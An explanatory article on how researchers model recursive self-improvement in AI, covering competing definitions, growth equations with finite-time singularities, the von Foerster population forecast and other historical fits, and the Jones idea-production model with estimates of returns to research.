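# How researchers model recursive self-improvement in AI, and the analogies behind the models

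## What a model of recursive self-improvement contains

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems. They may do a small part of the work, such as tuning one step in a successor's training, or all of it. Each improvement gives researchers a better tool for finding the next one, so the process forms a loop. People want to know how this loop affects the pace of progress, and in particular whether it could keep speeding progress up or would soon stop doing so.

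Researchers cannot run the loop in advance to see where it leads, so they build models of it. These are simplified descriptions, usually in equations, that let researchers work out what would follow if the descriptions were right. Much of the recent work adapts equations from the economics of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast such a loop could run, also points to earlier, little-known work by computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff's from 1985. Other writers reason by analogy with epidemics, nuclear chain reactions or the evolution of the brain.

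### The step Good left out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described the idea of recursive self-improvement before the term existed. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument takes up only a few lines of the paper, which is mostly about how brains hold meaning and memories.

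Good's reasoning is sound for the first new machine, but an explosion needs many rounds, and he gave no reason to expect later rounds to bring as much as the first. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor manages a 5% gain, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If every machine manages a 10% gain instead, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as good as the first machine.

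The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. His proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham's 2026 survey of the field's terms, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This is a claim about how research works, and it may be false. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it could fail. New ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may run short of something that intelligence alone does not provide, such as computing power.

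### Competing definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 onwards and may have coined it. Since then people have used it for quite different things. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe these differences in a note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They write that everyone has in mind some kind of feedback in which the capabilities of models help to improve models.

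Some people require only that. Whitfill and Cunningham put the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the web forum LessWrong in this group. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses a broad definition, which includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines recursive self-improvement as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which requires a speed-up but not a lasting one.

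Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human in the process. The researcher Nathan Lambert instead requires feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, meaning growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Cunningham records that Clark used the term more broadly in his own newsletter in June 2026, distinguishing a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding rise in the productivity of AI laboratories. In the technical literature, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions.

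Cunningham and colleagues respond by dropping the phrase as a technical term and defining narrower ones. *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A laboratory might still employ people because adoption is slow or the law requires it. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas most authors use it loosely for any rapid escalation that the loop drives.

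Some of these conditions can hold without the others. A laboratory could automate all its research, yet its progress could slow down if each new idea took more work to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate while people still chose the direction of the work.

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the labour of AI research, though people still supplied most of the judgement. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported in November that METR's researchers had examined Anthropic's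 internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, they also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Recursive self-improvement was therefore under way on the broad definition, but not on Favaro and Clark's. On Lambert's definition, the answer depends on whether the speed-up would keep growing, and judging that requires a model.

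### Stocks, flows and elasticities

A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a reservoir, and a flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the litres that run in each hour. In models of AI progress, the usual stock is algorithmic efficiency, written A. It is the inverse of the training compute (the computation used to train a model) needed to reach a given capability. If better methods let a laboratory match last year's model with half the computation, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give a rough measure of this growth, based on the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure A rose 700-fold, or by a factor of about two and a half each year. The matching flow is dA/dt, the efficiency gained per unit of time.

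A feedback loop exists when the stock affects its own flow. The simplest AI model in the same paper has two. The first is direct, since past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. In the second, which the authors call the core feedback loop, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster.

Economists compare the strength of loops using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes and add across separate chains. In an invented example, 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability makes research 0.4% faster, so the core loop has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the direct loop subtracts 0.3 because researchers have already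 found the easy ideas, the total is 0.5.

With outside inputs fixed, growth in A accelerates on its own when the total elasticity exceeds 1. The growth rate of A is the flow divided by the stock, so it rises when the flow grows by a larger percentage than A. If A rises by 1% and the flow rises by only 0.5%, the growth rate falls, even though each year's gain is larger than the last. Elasticities can change, so a loop's total can exceed 1 for a while and then drop below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

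A differential equation is a rule that ties the rate of change of a quantity to its present level. Any feedback loop has this form, which is why physicists, engineers and economists all reach for the same tool. The version that most modellers of AI start from is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k sets the overall pace and p, the growth exponent, is the total elasticity of the flow with respect to the stock. Anyone who knows k, p and today's A can calculate the whole future path. (Letters vary between authors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes r for this exponent, while other authors use r for the return to research, the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort.) The convenience has a price. A smooth curve stands in for what is really a series of separate models, and a power of A is only one of many rules that a modeller could have written down.

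### The parts of a model

Every model of recursive self-improvement needs a quantity that improves, a rule for how fast it improves, and the inputs the rule depends on. A complete model also includes a delay and a ceiling, though many modellers leave both out.

Many researchers choose algorithmic efficiency as the quantity that improves because it has a clear unit. Others use a test score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single number for each AI system. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The choice of quantity limits what the model can describe. If only algorithmic efficiency grows, the same computers can run more AI researchers, but those researchers are no smarter. *The Dynamics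 of Intelligence Explosions* calls this an efficiency explosion.

A model's result depends mostly on its rule for how extra research labour turns into progress. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automated AI research, starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory's efficiency gains are roughly 400% a year, and considers how much automated researchers would add. If gains scale with the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would produce gains of 4,000% a year. If people were already finding most of the practical improvements, the figure might be 800%, or only 480%. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of more than eight, though all three assume the same extra labour.

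A model also needs inputs, which include people, data, and computing power for training models, running experiments and running the AI systems that do the research. A modeller has to decide which of these come from outside the feedback loop and which the loop supplies. If the stock of chips is fixed, all acceleration must come from software, but if better AI earns money that buys more chips, those chips can also be used to improve AI. Two modellers could therefore agree on every elasticity in the software loop and still disagree about whether progress accelerates, because one of them holds the number of chips constant.

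The delay, or generation time, is the time between finding an improvement and using it to make the next one. In that time, laboratories have to train a new system, test it and put it to work. The equation above has no term for this delay, so in the equation an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it.

Some ceilings on improvement are unknown, but others can be calculated. For example, if the low-level code that runs a calculation on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Growth that meets a ceiling follows an S-curve, steep at first and then flat. The early part looks like growth without limit because the limiting force is still tiny. In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark allow that their rising trends may turn out to be S-curves but think a stall unlikely, partly because no curve they can measure has bent yet. However,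 they would see the same evidence if the trends were S-curves that had not yet reached the bend.

### What a modeller borrows from an analogy

An analogy becomes a model when someone takes *variables*, a *law*, or *numerical values* from a familiar case and applies them to AI research. Taking variables means deciding which quantities in AI research correspond to which quantities in the familiar case. A law is a rule for how the variables change together. Each of the three needs its own justification, because a good match between the variables is no evidence that the law carries over, and a law can carry over with entirely different numerical values.

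*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* borrows a law from mechanics to explain why further progress in AI might require more and more resources. A car needs about twice as much energy to go from 200 to 250 miles per hour as from 100 to 150. Mechanics doesn't apply to AI research, so the claim about AI needs separate evidence, and the essay gives some from measurements of how model performance changes with computing power. Models can also borrow numerical values, which are easier to overlook. Economists have found that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to past ones is well below 1. Using that figure in a model of AI assumes that new ideas become harder to find in software about as fast as they do in farming or chipmaking.

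Compound interest is a simple analogy for recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky uses similar language in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he writes of returns on "cognitive reinvestment". An account that holds $100 at 5% annual interest holds $105 after one year, $110.25 after two, and about $200 after 14. The parts of this example correspond to parts of AI research as follows.

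| At the bank | In AI research | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The balance | Algorithmic efficiency | Mostly. Both are stocks, and new gains build on old ones. |
| The interest payment | Efficiency gained in a given period | Yes. Both are flows into the stock. |
| Leaving the interest in the account | Using the improved system for research | Partly. The bank does it automatically; a laboratory must train, test and deploy. |
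| The interest rate | The growth rate of efficiency | No. A contract fixes the bank's rate, while growth in efficiency may slow or quicken as efficiency rises. |
| A depositor who does nothing | Researchers, chips and data | No. Research stops without them. |
| Every dollar earns the same | Skill at different research tasks | No. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% in writing code for running finished models. |
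| No upper limit on the balance | Limits on how efficient an algorithm can be | No. |

The variables in compound interest carry over to self-improvement fairly well, but the growth law does not. A fixed interest rate is the same assumption as the proportionality thesis, so someone who argues from compound interest to an explosion has assumed the step that Good left out. Even with that assumption, the growth rate would not rise, because compound interest is the case p = 1, in which the balance grows by the same percentage forever. For the growth rate to rise, the bank would have to pay 5% on 100 dollars and more than 5% on 200, and ordinary banking gives no reason to expect a similar pattern in research.

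The analogy with compound interest also misleads about timing. A bank that offers 10% a year and pays it monthly divides the rate by twelve, so the depositor earns about 10.5% over the year. But if a laboratory becomes 10% more efficient with each round of research, and shortens the round from a year to a month without reducing that gain, its efficiency more than triples in a year.

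## Growth equations and the population analogy

Compound interest is the case p = 1 of the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p. To see what other values of p imply, one has to solve the equation, which means finding A at every date and not only its rate of change. Moving everything that involves A to one side gives dA/A^p = k dt, and adding up both sides over time gives the path. If A is 1 at the start, the solution for any p other than 1 is

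A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

At p = 1 this formula would divide by zero, and the solution is instead the exponential A(t) = e^(kt).

### Growth below, at and above p = 1

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. A then initially grows at 50% a year, whatever the value of p. The paths for different values of p separate slowly at first and then very fast.

| Year | A at p = 0.8 | A at p = 1 | A at p = 1.2 |
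|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 8 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At p = 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.1t)^5. A increases by more each year than the year before, but its growth rate falls from 50% to about 26% by year 9. Growth is slower at lower exponents. A grows roughly as the square of time at p = 0.5, linearly at p = 0, and more slowly still when p is negative.

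At p = 1.2 the bracket is 1 − 0.1t, so A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)⁵. The bracket reaches zero in year 10, and A becomes infinite. For any p above 1, this happens t* = 1/((p − 1)k) years from the start. Mathematicians call it a finite-time singularity, and the curve leading up to it is a hyperbola.

Doubling times show how infinitely many doublings can fit into ten years. At p = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. At p = 0.8, the first takes 1.49 years and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. At p = 1.2, the first takes 1.29 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so the total, 1.29 + 1.13 + 0.98 and so on, never exceeds 10 years.

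Economists call p = 1 a knife edge because even a tiny change in the exponent alters where the path ends, though it has little effect on the near future. At p = 1, A is 90 after nine years and never reaches infinity. At p = 1.01, A is about 100 after nine years but reaches infinity in year 200. At p = 1.1, it reaches infinity in year 20. An error of 0.1 in the exponent can therefore move a forecast by decades, yet would be hard to detect in the data after two years of growth.

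### The doomsday forecast

Demographers wrote equations of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI. Thomas Malthus assumed that a population grows in proportion to its size, which is the case p = 1. Pierre-François Verhulst thought growth must slow as resources run out, so he subtracted a term proportional to the square of the population and obtained an S-curve. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that Verhulst's correction has the wrong sign for human history, because the population grew faster than exponentially.

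In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a professor at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, offered a reason for this in the journal *Science*. Animals in a crowded environment compete, but people can also communicate and form what the three called coalitions against the hazards of nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. They supposed that the growth rate per person rises as a power of the number of people, which gives the growth equation with p above 1. They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

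The best fit had p almost exactly 2, with a typical error of about 7%. At p = 2, the population in billions is about 180 divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. The fit put the singularity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and his coauthors chose 13 November because it was his birthday.

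The rule forecast population well for three decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay from the same year by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the rule consistently outperformed conventional projections, which were too low throughout the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The population fell behind the forecast from about 1993, according to SciTechDaily.

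After that the gap widened quickly. For July 2026 the rule gives nearly 500 billion people, while StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), using United Nations projections, gives 8.3 billion. It puts growth at 0.83% a year, whereas the rule implied 1.5% in 1960 and 3.8% by 2000. Falling birth rates account for the difference. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, about the cut that von Foerster and his students had recommended to keep their forecast from coming true. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* gives 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and the UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

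Birchenall faults von Foerster for treating the demographic conditions of his own time as permanent, not for his mathematics. The exponent of 2 combined two effects: more people produced better living conditions, and better living conditions produced more people. The second effect ended when people who were living better began to have fewer children.

AI research has a counterpart to each link. More AI researchers may find more improvements, and more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. No decision like a couple's choice to have a smaller family comes between an efficiency gain and the extra researchers, so the demographic slowdown is weak evidence that the AI loop will slow down too. It is much stronger evidence against extrapolating a fitted exponent without checking whether each link behind it still holds. The 1960 population fit drew on 2,000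 years of data, far more than any model of AI progress has.

### Fits to longer histories

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a different mechanism for the population equation in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology made populations larger but not richer, because they grew until food per head was back at subsistence. These assumptions make the growth rate proportional to the population, so p is again 2. Kremer compared growth rates with population levels over a million years and found roughly that relationship until recent times.

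He also tested this without relying on world totals. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these isolated populations should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect them. The regions' order by technological development did match their order by size, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides population.

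Robin Hanson, also an economist, read the long record differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted a combination of three exponential modes, which he labelled hunting, farming and industry, to a series for world economic output covering two million years. Their doubling times were about 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The world economy has not grown as fast as the last of these, because in his fit the present is still a mixture of farming and industry. Growth keeps a steady rate within each mode and jumps when a new one takes over, so no mode contains a singularity. Hanson took this pattern as weakly suggesting that another mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

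In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy returned to a single growth law but added randomness to it. Earlier fits had treated each departure from the curve as an isolated error. In his model, a random shock such as a plague changes the level from which all later growth proceeds, so the model produces a range of possible futures as well as a best estimate. He fitted it to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and the median simulated path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the economic system is unstable over long periods, not as a forecast, and noted that recent growth had been slower than the model predicts.

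In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that most population estimates for the period before about 1500 are too unreliable to show whether growth rose smoothly with population. Historians infer figures such as the world's population in 5000 BCE from thin evidence and assumptions. The acceleration around the Industrial Revolution is well documented, but a single jump explains it as well as a smooth law does. If Garfinkel is right, the early data add little support for Kremer's and Roodman's curves or for Hanson's first two modes.

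Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found three successive growth patterns. In his fit, the population grew almost exponentially until about 3000 BCE, taking close to 3,000 years to triple, and then growth accelerated slightly. If that second pattern had continued, the population would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and from then until about 2000 the data follow a hyperbola with its singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

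This limits how far one can trust a good fit. Von Foerster and his students claimed that Elizabeth I, with the population data of her day, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's curve, a forecaster in her reign would have missed the date by about 1,100 years, because the constant in the equation was about to change for reasons the equation does not include. Yakovenko's figures for the early period are reconstructions, so Garfinkel's objection applies to them too. But the population data are better for the period around 1700, when the step occurs, and the step supports Hanson's picture of a change of regime more than Kremer's single law.

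### What a model with an infinity can still claim

Hardly anyone who uses such an equation for AI expects A to become infinite. Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone does. Modellers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*. They claim only that it describes a substantial part of the path better than an equally simple curve, such as an exponential.

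That can still be a strong claim. Suppose algorithms in the worked example can reach at most 10,000 times their starting efficiency, and the limit has no effect until A is close to it. A reaches the limit after about 8.4 years at p = 1.2, and after about 18.4 years at p = 1. That ten-year difference would matter a great deal to a government planning for such systems, even though A stays finite on both paths. A hyperbola may also cover a very large range of capability even if it fits for only a short time. At p = 1.2 and without the limit, A rises 32-fold between years 8 and 9.

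The population forecast was more accurate for 1975 than the demographers' projections, but useless for 2026. Ord notes that physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign of where some process outside the model must take over. Here that process was the fall in birth rates, which had made the forecast obsolete three decades before 2026. Nothing in the equation indicated what the process would be or how early it would start.

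Nor did the earlier data. Yakovenko modifies his hyperbola so that it bends into a peak instead of going to infinity. The original and modified curves differ by less than 1% in 1700 and by about 9% in 1960, then by 44% in 2000. Someone with every population estimate up to 1900 could not have told which curve the world was on. The modified version may not last either: it has the population peaking in 2030 at 8.23 billion, a level that the UN-based figures had already passed by July 2026. (He used World Bank data, which run slightly lower.)

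### Rules other than a power of A

All these forecasts take for granted that the speed of progress is a power of the current level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces that assumption with the more general equation

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any rule that assigns a speed of progress to each level of A. For growth to be super-exponential, f(A)/A, which is the growth rate, has to rise without limit as A rises. One might expect this to guarantee an infinity at a finite date, but it doesn't.

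The test for a finite date follows from the fact that time equals distance divided by speed. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb from the starting level A₀ gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at that date and growth is singular; otherwise, A never reaches infinity. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero throughout, or growth stalls. For a power law, the total is finite exactly when p is above 1, which agrees with the solution above.

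If f(A) = kA log A, where log is the natural logarithm, the growth rate is k log A. This rate keeps rising as A grows, so growth is super-exponential. With k = 0.5 again and A starting at 2, the first doubling takes 1.39 years, the second 0.81 and the third 0.58. The hundredth takes about a week. But the doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., and the sum of that series grows without limit, so A never completes infinitely many doublings in a finite time. The first thousand doublings take just under 14 years and the first million just under 28. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as a double exponential.

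Ord works out the paths for a range of rules, leaving out constants:

| Speed of progress f(A) | Shape of the path A(t) | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

The last row shows that a quantity can stay small for most of the time before it reaches a singularity. If A starts at 0 and follows dA/dt = e^A, with t in years, the singularity comes at year 1, but A is still only about 4.6 when 99% of that year has passed.

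No value of p gives the behaviour of A log A. At p = 1 the power law yields an exponential, and at any higher value, however close to 1, it yields a singularity. A modeller who starts from kA^p and finds growth faster than exponential will therefore always calculate a date at which A becomes infinite, because the equation allows no other kind of faster-than-exponential growth. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the power law, this looks like hyperbolic growth. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date.

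Measuring the exponent does not remove the difficulty, because experimenters can observe how the speed of progress responds to A only over the range A has covered so far. Under the rule A log A, the measured exponent would be 1 + 1/log A, which stays above 1 but falls as A grows, from 1.43 when A is 10 to about 1.2 when A is 150 and 1.07 when A is a million. Near A = 150, a power law with p = 1.2 and a suitable constant matches A log A to within 3% for every A between 55 and 400. Measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to distinguish the two. If k = 0.5 in the A log A rule, A goes from 150 to infinity in two years under the matching power law, but to about 800,000 under A log A.

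That second outcome is just as dramatic for most practical purposes, so some questions don't depend on the distinction. For example, you would get the same answer from either rule if you asked whether efficiency could rise a hundredfold within two years. The choice of rule matters for claims about a particular date or about how long acceleration can go on.

Likewise, a measured exponent below 1 does not rule out a singularity, since f might rise more steeply at levels of A that nobody has reached. The integral covers all levels of A, and any finite range adds only a finite amount of time. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against, but he regards both as limited evidence. He suggests also tracking how the exponent changes, which is the right approach if f might grow like A log A, though detecting a drift from 1.2 to 1.1 requires better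 data than measuring 1.2.

How plausible this is depends on whether research could follow such a rule. Ord suggests one way it could. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Their combined contribution is then A log A. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form, with the same reasoning, in a 2003 exchange with Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec. He preferred it because it avoids an infinity, which he thought was impossible in a finite world, and he believed that double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data on technology.

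Ord concedes that the range of rules between exponential and singular growth is narrow. The speed of progress could easily fall below this range if ideas become even slightly harder to find or researchers duplicate some of one another's work. He would give this intermediate case little attention if improvement were truly continuous, but it becomes much more important in his analysis once each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time.

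## Research as the production of ideas

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, the outcome depends on whether p is above or below 1, but the equation gives no way to work out p for a particular kind of research. A model from economics provides one by treating ideas as a product, with researchers and existing knowledge as the inputs, and splitting p into parts that one can try to measure separately. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement adapt this model to AI.

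### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the productivity of a whole economy, meaning how much it produces from given amounts of labour and capital, while in models of AI, A is algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that represents how productive each researcher is.

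The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. In practice, some researchers will work on the same idea without knowing it, and larger groups spend more time coordinating, so λ is probably lower. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. Economists call these diminishing returns the stepping-on-toes effect.

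The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists call this effect fishing out. Dividing the equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β). At β = 0.4, every doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24% if the number of researchers stays the same.

An earlier model, published by Paul Romer in 1990, corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. In that case, a fixed number of researchers keeps A growing at the same rate forever. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls towards zero unless the number of researchers rises.

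Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. Growth in A then settles at 5% a year, because at that rate the boost from new researchers (0.5 × 4% = 2%) offsets the drag from harder ideas (0.4 × 5% = 2%). If A grew faster, the drag would exceed the boost and growth would slow. In general, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. This ratio, called the return to research, r, is 1.25 here, so each doubling of the number of researchers eventually brings 1.25 doublings of A.

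According to Ord, Jones also attributed the extra researchers to population growth. Jones suggested that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that this growth in turn drove the exponential rise in technology.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Romer's and Jones's models make different predictions about how A grows when the number of researchers is fixed. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested these predictions on American data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. If Romer's model is right, research productivity stays constant.

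"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers in the whole US economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. Research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

An economy-wide figure can be misleading, however. If most growth comes from new kinds of product, and each product has its own team, the total number of researchers may rise while research on each product stays as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This means research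 productivity has fallen by 6.8% a year. They found declines of about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and similar declines for research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the companies they sampled.

Despite these declines, r is not low everywhere. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by about 6.8%, so r, the ratio of the two rates, is roughly 5. Bloom and colleagues' preferred estimate for the US economy as a whole corresponds to an r of about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of research effort in chips still produced roughly five doublings of density.

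Part of this gap comes from the choice of units. Tracking the width of a transistor instead of the number per square millimetre would halve the measured growth rate, and so halve r, for the same research. An r above 1 has a special meaning only if A is measured in the right unit, and it had no such meaning for chips, because denser chips did not do the research that led to the next ones.

Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports considerable agreement on what the data show when research productivity is measured this way. The cause of the decline is less certain. Research productivity in the Jones model falls both when ideas become harder to find and when a growing number of researchers duplicate one another's work, and the ratio Bloom and colleagues calculated combines the two effects.

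Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to separate them using the same US data and could not. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data gave them only about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations. The data also did not establish that more researchers meant faster progress, since a relationship as strong as the one they found would appear by chance about 13% of the time if there were none. Erdil and colleagues argue that anyone who believes the number of researchers drove US productivity needs other grounds for believing it, though they do not claim that research is useless.

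### Replacing researchers with AI

In Jones's account, L is a number of people, and it responds to technology only slowly. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that each is as good as a human researcher. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power, C, can run more of these systems when each needs less computation. The quantity of AI labour is then

L = C × A

Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

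dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Because C is constant, this is the growth equation from before with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 when λ > β, or equivalently when r = λ/β > 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger.

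This also means that A must be measured so that doubling it represents a doubling of AI labour. Otherwise, comparing r with 1 is meaningless.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.25 and p is 1.1. Each doubling takes about 93% as long as the previous one, since 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.933. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the second takes 0.93 units, the third 0.87, and so on. The series sums to 1/(1 − 0.933), so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 units. If the first doubling took three months, A would become infinite after a little under four years.

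The acceleration is small at first. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 7.5 units instead of the 10 needed at a steady pace. The table compares this case with others.

| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, in first doublings | Time to infinity, in first doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 93% | 7.5 | 15 |
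| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 87% | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 107% | 14 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 200% | 1,023 | Never |

The top two rows have the same r, but the second reaches infinity in about half the time because the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Whether growth accelerates at all depends only on their ratio. In the last row, r is close to the estimate for the US economy. If AI research had that r, automating it would cause an initial jump in speed, after which each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

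### Estimates of r for software

On a steady growth path, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so the simplest way to estimate r is to divide the first growth rate by the second. Erdil and colleagues checked this shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records. They measured its efficiency by how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one, and its research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes the project runs each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4.

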